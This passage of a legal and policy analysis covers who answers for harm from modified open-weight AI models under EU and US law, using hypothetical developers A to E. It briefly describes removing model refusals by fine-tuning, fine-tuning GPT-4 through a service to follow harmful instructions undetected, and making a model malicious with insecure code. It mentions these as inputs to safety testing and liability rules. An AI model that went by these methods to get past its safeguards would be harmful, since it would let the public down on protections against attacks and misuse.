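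Some first developers can't afford such a test. A's training run would take about 400,000 hours on one H100 chip at half its peak speed, or roughly $1 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour. An attack with the budget OpenAI imagined could cost more than that. But removing the refusals and repeating the dangerous requests is much cheaper, and A could reasonably owe at least that simpler test.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

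If the worst-case test finds a dangerous ability, A can try to remove it from the model. This is the only safeguard that a modifier cannot simply switch off, because the model no longer has the ability.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model it made by further training Kimi K3. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting security flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

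Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A model succeeded if it made the target run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts. The version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

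The cuts doubled the share of attacks that failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only a sixth of the gain over K3 that the model would otherwise have made, and the released version is still very good at hacking. This supports the reply A might give its critics, that skill at attacking software is hard to separate from skill at writing it. It also weakens the claim that a first developer who skipped such filtering caused a later attack, since most attacks would have worked even with it.

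OpenAI had an even less encouraging result in biology. It roughly halved several sets of biological training data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model whose data had not been reduced this way. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests, so half of the material was apparently enough to learn from.

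Neither comparison shows how easily a modifier could restore the missing knowledge. Someone with a good collection of attack code might easily restore Moonshot's 9.5 points. That person would then have added an ability as well as removed a safeguard, which strengthens the case against them.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what models can do in hacking, and Maier notes that it compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is a weak standard for an open model, because users can run K3.1 Pro where nobody is watching, whereas the owner of a closed model can watch for attacks and block them. The standard also rises whenever a closed model improves, so it sets no upper limit on the danger.

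### Restricting changes and setting terms

A company that hosts its model can also control how customers fine-tune it. Williams and colleagues suggest checking who the customers are, refusing to train on material about biological or chemical weapons, and running extra checks on any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute. The compute threshold would not affect B, who used less than a millionth of the original compute. Screening the data is more useful but not foolproof, because researchers have trained GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions through OpenAI's own service without triggering its defences.

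A's main tool for published weights is the licence, which could forbid modifiers to remove refusals and specify how much fine-tuning A considers safe. These terms would give A a claim against D, an identifiable company with customers, but would have little effect on B, who is anonymous.

A can also lose its open-source exemption from some of the AI Act's duties if its licence is too restrictive. Orrick explains that the exemption requires freedom to use, modify and redistribute the model, although the Commission accepts specific safety terms that reasonably restrict its use in dangerous applications. A ban on using the model for cyberattacks should be acceptable. A ban on removing the model's refusals is less certain to be accepted, because it restricts modification rather than use. Developers of open models would be more willing to include such a ban if the Commission confirmed that it was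 compatible with the exemption.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

Model providers can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must decide before release whether those risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin.

The margin has to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, capabilities the tests missed, and safeguards that people might bypass or disable. That wording fits later fine-tuning well. A signatory that plans to publish weights can hardly assume that the model's refusals will stay in place, so a worst-case test is an obvious way to set the margin. But the *Code of Practice* lets the signatory choose the size of the margin, provided it is appropriate for the risk.

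Signatories must also monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include watching public forums and software repositories, and collecting reports of people breaking the terms of use. Signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which lets outsiders check the developer's worst-case assessment. If a signatory has good reason to think its safeguards have become much less effective, it must review its whole approach to managing risk.

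These are sensible duties for a first developer, and monitoring is one of the few A could still carry out after publishing the weights. A does not have to monitor, though, because its model is probably well below the systemic-risk class.

### Who documents a small change

The *Code of Practice* also commits signatories to keep their documentation up to date, including for new versions of the same model. It is much less clear who should update the documentation when someone else made the new version. Orrick points out that, for changes below the EU's one-third threshold, neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify which party must ensure the modified model complies. If nobody updates the documents, they will describe a model that may have different biases and risks from the one people are using.

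Orrick thinks the rules imply that the duty stays with the original provider, even though it did not make the change. An exception may apply if the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. On Orrick's reading, A would have to document B's fine-tune. But the Act does not require B to tell A anything, so A might not know that B's model exists.

The gap may be even wider for A. If A qualifies for the open-source exemption, it does not owe the technical documentation for its own model, so it has nothing to update on B's behalf.

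Orrick suggests that the first developer can use a contract to require modifiers to report their changes, supply the necessary documents, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. This works when two companies negotiate a licence, but it works badly for a file that anyone can download. Such conditions could also endanger the open-source exemption.

A better answer is to give the modifier a small duty of its own. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could add to the first developer's documentation instead of writing it from scratch. B would need to write perhaps a page that names A's model and describes the new data, the training method and the results of a refusal test. B already has all of this information, or could get it in an afternoon, while A could get it only from B. The modifier is therefore the party that can document even a small change with the least effort.

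### Testing the base and modified models together

B's version of that page would be far more useful if A had already tested the base model. Williams and colleagues want first developers to recommend tests for modified models. They want modifiers who suspect a higher risk to assess it, possibly together with the first developer. They also suggest that a modifier might meet its duty by showing that its model stays within the first developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

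Suppose A's model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests as released, and to 50% after A's own worst-case fine-tuning. A publishes both figures. If B's version then scores 45% on the same test, A had already foreseen a result that harmful when it decided to release the model. A should have to defend that decision, and B should have to explain why it removed the safeguards. If B's version scores 70%, B's data probably added something new, or A's test was too weak. A and B would have to work together to find out which, because B has the data and A has the experts.

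Under this arrangement, A has a reason to do the worst-case test poorly, because a low figure makes the release look safe and makes later modifiers look as if they went beyond what A could foresee. An independent evaluator should therefore run the test, or at least repeat it.

Some of the test questions would be too dangerous to publish, so modifiers could not run the full test themselves, but A could run it for them. At the earlier estimate of $8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP for 10,000 answers, testing as many models as Qwen has derivatives would take about 6,000 hours on one chip if they were all the size of A's. That would cost roughly $15,000 at $2.50 an hour, before the cost of grading the answers. A first developer could therefore test modified models cheaply even after publishing its weights, provided that modifiers sent them in or it collected them from Hugging Face.

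## Who pays when a modified model does harm

Cheap testing will still miss some faults, and some of those will hurt people. An injured person can sue whether or not the defendant had to test or document the model. A court can order B to pay even though B is far below the EU's one-third threshold, and it can hold several parties liable for the same harm.

European claimants can seek compensation in two main ways. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Under ordinary negligence law, which differs between countries, the claimant has to show that someone was at fault.

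### The new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither set of rules until a correction in May 2026. Earlier models stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. If B modifies one of A's earlier models next year, B's version may come under the new rules while A's stays under the old.

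A directive does not bind private companies in a country until that country puts it into national law, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven were at earlier stages and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Germany passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

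### Which products and which harms

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text from shortly before adoption, give AI systems as an example. They don't mention model weights, and they exclude mere information, such as e-books and source code. A's lawyer could argue that a file of weights is only information. That argument seems weak, because a model does harm by running, and a product's components can be intangible. Hacker and Holweg assume that the rules cover models.

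Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. If a cyberattack wipes someone's family photos, they can claim the cost of recovering them. A company's lost revenue, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not covered.

The victim of a cyberattack also has to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse. But recital 46 describes this as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a cyberattack is not lawful. The victim could reply that the public expects models to refuse to help with cyberattacks. That might persuade a court, but the AI Act doesn't require a model of A's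 size to refuse anything. This victim may well have to sue in negligence instead.

### Suing A, B, C and D

Harm from bad medical advice is an easier case, because the injured person was using the product as intended. Suppose B fine-tunes A's model on medical questions, and a misplaced decimal point in B's data makes the model recommend ten times the right dose of a drug. C merges B's model with E's. D compresses the merged model and sells it inside a health app under D's own name. A patient follows the app's advice and spends a month in hospital. A, B, C, D and E are all EU companies acting in the course of business, and they released everything after 8 December 2026.

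| Party | Why the patient can sue | What the patient must show | Most promising defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | It makes the app and sells it under its own name | The app was defective and caused the injury | Nobody could have discovered the fault at the time |
| C | Its merge is a component of the app | The merge was defective and made the app defective | The fault lies in how D designed the app |
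| B | Its fine-tune went into the merge, and B may count as the manufacturer of a modified model | B's model was defective and made the app defective | The fault lies in a part that B did not change |
| A | Its base model went into everything else | A's own model was defective and made the app defective | The base model recommends safe doses |

D is the obvious party for the patient to sue. A manufacturer is liable for faulty components that it built into its product, so the patient can win against D without finding out whose change caused the error. Warning that the app may make mistakes won't protect D from liability, because a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing its possible side effects. If A were outside the EU, the patient could also sue whoever imported A's model into the EU.

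When several parties are liable, the patient can hold them *jointly and severally* liable. This means the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them but can't collect it twice.

### Help with proof

The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That would be hard for someone who has seen only a chat window, so the directive eases the burden. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order D to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If D fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the app was defective. If the app was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

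If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works. Reed Smith notes that the drafts in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make proof easier still for claimants there.

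Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. If a court presumed that A's model was defective, A could put the patient's question to a preserved copy and show that it recommends the right dose. A company that kept neither a copy nor its test records would have much more trouble.

The defence that nobody could have discovered the fault depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the defendant knew. D could have found the wrong dose by asking the app about common drugs, so the defence fails here. It might have succeeded for a modifier who made a model malicious in 2024 by training it on insecure code, because researchers did not publish that effect until 2025. Finland does not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

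### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

In the European Union, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it in the course of business, counts as its manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

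These conditions don't mention compute, so a short fine-tune can meet them. But under the condition about foresight, careful work by A could help B avoid liability. If A had tested how its model behaves after someone removes the refusals, and recorded the result in its risk assessment, B could argue that A foresaw the change and that it was therefore not substantial. A court could avoid this by reading "foreseen" as covering only changes that A had planned for and judged safe. Recital 39 suggests a looser test, under which a change in the risk profile is enough, but a recital cannot override an article.

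A change that A makes itself is within A's control. If B uploads its medical data to A's fine-tuning service, A performs the training, so A cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the original release.

A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This rule works well for a car whose new owner replaced the brakes before the airbag failed. It is unclear what would count as a "part" of a neural network. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, and even a separate adapter can affect any answer. If a part could mean an ability, B might argue that it changed the model's medical knowledge but not its knowledge of hacking. That reading better fits how people use models, but B would have to support it with tests, since fine-tuning on one subject can change behaviour in others.

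Claims normally expire ten years after a product's release, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. A claim against B can therefore outlast one against A.

### Hobbyists and open models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not count as placing it on the market unless the uploader does so commercially. A hobbyist whose licence is too restrictive to count as open source is probably exempt too, because the directive only covers commercial supply.

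If B and C were hobbyists, the patient could not use the directive against either. D would still be liable for the whole injury, because a business that builds free software into its product is liable for the software's defects. The exemption therefore moves the cost to the first business in the chain. This is defensible because D chose the model, earned money from it and could have tested it, but the liability may surprise a small company that thought the model was free.

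A's position is harder to predict. A gives away its weights to attract customers for its paid services, and the European Union treats even free products as commercial when the supply has a business character, as in a sponsoring campaign. A court could reasonably see A's release that way. Much of the law's practical effect on open models will depend on whether courts treat such releases as commercial.

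### If D only quantized the model

Suppose D has no app and only compresses C's merge and supplies the file to customers under C's name. If the rounding left the advice about doses unchanged, D is probably a distributor, not a manufacturer. As a distributor, D would be liable only if the patient can't identify a responsible party in the EU, asks D to name one or to name D's own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. D can avoid liability by naming C, which is a good reason to record a model's parent.

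If the rounding caused the wrong dose, D increased the risk and may well count as a manufacturer. D would struggle to argue that the defect was in a part it had not touched, because rounding affects nearly every weight. If D had put its own name on the file and presented itself as the maker, it would be a manufacturer regardless of what the rounding did.

The website that hosts the file is less likely to be liable. It can be liable like a distributor only if it lets consumers buy from traders, gives the impression that it or someone under its authority supplies the product, and then fails to name a responsible party. A page of free downloads under the uploaders' names does not meet these conditions.

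### If C's second parent is anonymous

Now suppose the wrong dose came from E's fine-tune instead of B's, and E is an anonymous account. The patient's claims against C and D don't change. B can clear itself by showing that its own model outputs the right dose. C cannot pass its loss on to E, so in effect it pays for merging a stranger's model without testing the result. If C were a hobbyist, the loss would stay with D.

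### How the parties settle among themselves

Under national law, a party that has paid the patient can seek contributions from the others. Suppose D pays €200,000, and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to B for the bad data, 30% to D for selling a health app without checking its doses, and 10% to C. D can then recover €120,000 from B and €20,000 from C. If B is bankrupt, German law would divide B's share between C and D in proportion to their own shares, so C would pay €50,000 in total and D €150,000.

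The directive leaves the percentages to national courts. Hacker and Holweg propose that, in discrimination cases, the original provider should reimburse the modifier and the business using the model for everything they paid if the original model produces the same discriminatory output. This is fair when the modification made no difference. But if B's training turned an occasional fault into a frequent one, B should bear part of the cost.

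### Claims in negligence

National negligence law can cover harms and parties that the directive leaves out, including companies as victims and hobbyists as defendants. Hacker and Holweg say each party must do what is possible, reasonable and appropriate given its control over the system. Courts may use the AI Act as a guide to what counts as careful. In Germany and the Netherlands, breaking a law that protects individuals can itself support a claim for damages, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a law. A modifier that falls below every threshold in the Act has no provider duties, but it must still take ordinary care.

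In 2013, a German court ruled on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested defamatory search terms. The court held that Google had to act once it knew about the problem. By analogy, D would be in a weak position if it kept selling the app after a pharmacist reported the wrong dose.

Victims usually have to prove fault themselves, which is difficult. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act, however, does not compensate the patient in this example.

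### Should a new provider also be a new manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should also count as a new manufacturer under the directive, if they supply the model commercially and outside the first developer's control. The directive takes its idea of a substantial modification from product safety law, but the EU's general product safety regulation and the AI Act define the term differently. Since the AI Act is the more specific law for AI, they conclude that its definition should apply. Companies would then have only one test to apply, and a change could not count as substantial under only one of the two laws.

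This depends heavily on the test for becoming a provider. The AI Act's definition covers only high-risk systems, and for models there is only the Commission's non-binding guideline. If the one-third rule also decided who was a manufacturer, hardly any fine-tuner would count as one, even a B whose data led to patients being poisoned. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result by including risk in their test as well, but the Commission has not adopted that test.

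The two classifications also serve different purposes. A high threshold for regulatory duties saves thousands of harmless modifiers from paperwork. Liability requires no paperwork and, apart from insurance, costs modifiers little unless somebody gets hurt, so their number is a much weaker reason to limit liability.

A strict match would not fit the directive's text either, because a company can become a manufacturer just by putting its name on someone else's product. It would be better to keep only half of the proposal, so that becoming a new provider is enough to make a modifier a manufacturer, but staying below the provider threshold does not protect it from claims.

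### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. If A published a sound base model and never dealt with B, neither condition is met.

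In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a claim of this kind proceed against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son, who used a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. She alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The court did not decide whether Google was liable, and the parties later agreed to settle. Google's alleged involvement was also much closer than that of a developer who only releases weights for others to download.

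Many states give the manufacturer a defence if someone substantially altered the product after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable for the alteration. Developer A would compare the safety gate to its model's refusals.

The same court later limited this defence. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim proceed because there was evidence that the maker had purposely designed a forklift to be usable without its overhead guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder after an employer had removed the guard, and the court held that a maker may have to warn about the dangers of foreseeable modifications. A warning on A's model card might have protected the patient by alerting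 D, but it would not protect the victim of a cyberattack, who never chose to use the model.

Other states give foreseeability more weight. In Michigan, a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by an alteration unless the alteration was reasonably foreseeable. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio ruling, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, which accepted that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A can easily foresee that someone will remove a popular model's refusals, so A could be less likely to be held liable in New York than in Michigan or Ohio. But in many states the victim must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. That could be difficult, because Moonshot's filtering prevented few of the attacks in its tests.

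Legislators have begun to mention modifiers directly. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. B can still argue that it did not cause the harm, or that others were at fault. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI and could make a business that substantially modifies a system liable as its developer.

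Many states have also limited joint and several liability, so a defendant may pay only its own share. If B is responsible for 60% of the patient's loss and nobody can find B, the patient may not recover that 60%. Under the EU's rules, the patient could collect it from D.

### What contracts and licences can change

Companies can agree by contract which of them finally bears a loss. D could require C to reimburse any damages caused by the merge, or to carry insurance. Orrick suggests that a first developer's licence could state that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. Such terms protect a company only to the extent that the other party can pay. If B promised to cover A's losses up to €1 million but has €5,000 in the bank, A will recover very little.

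No contract can limit what the patient recovers under the directive. Open licences often supply a model "as is" and exclude all liability, which may weaken D's claim against A, but the patient never agreed to those terms. If the maker of a defective software component was a small company when it released the component, the directive lets the company that built it into a product agree in advance not to claim the money back from the maker. D's customers could still sue both companies.

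Licence terms may nevertheless affect a victim's claim indirectly, because a change counts as within A's control if A "authorises or consents to" it. An open licence permits everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading could put B's changes within A's control. B would then not count as a new manufacturer, and A could not argue that the defect came later. The European Union interprets consent more narrowly for components, since a manufacturer does not consent to their integration merely by making it possible or failing to prohibit it. A general permission to strangers probably shouldn't count as control either, but the text is unclear on this. A could reduce the risk by forbidding the removal of refusals, though it might then lose the AI Act's open-source exemption.
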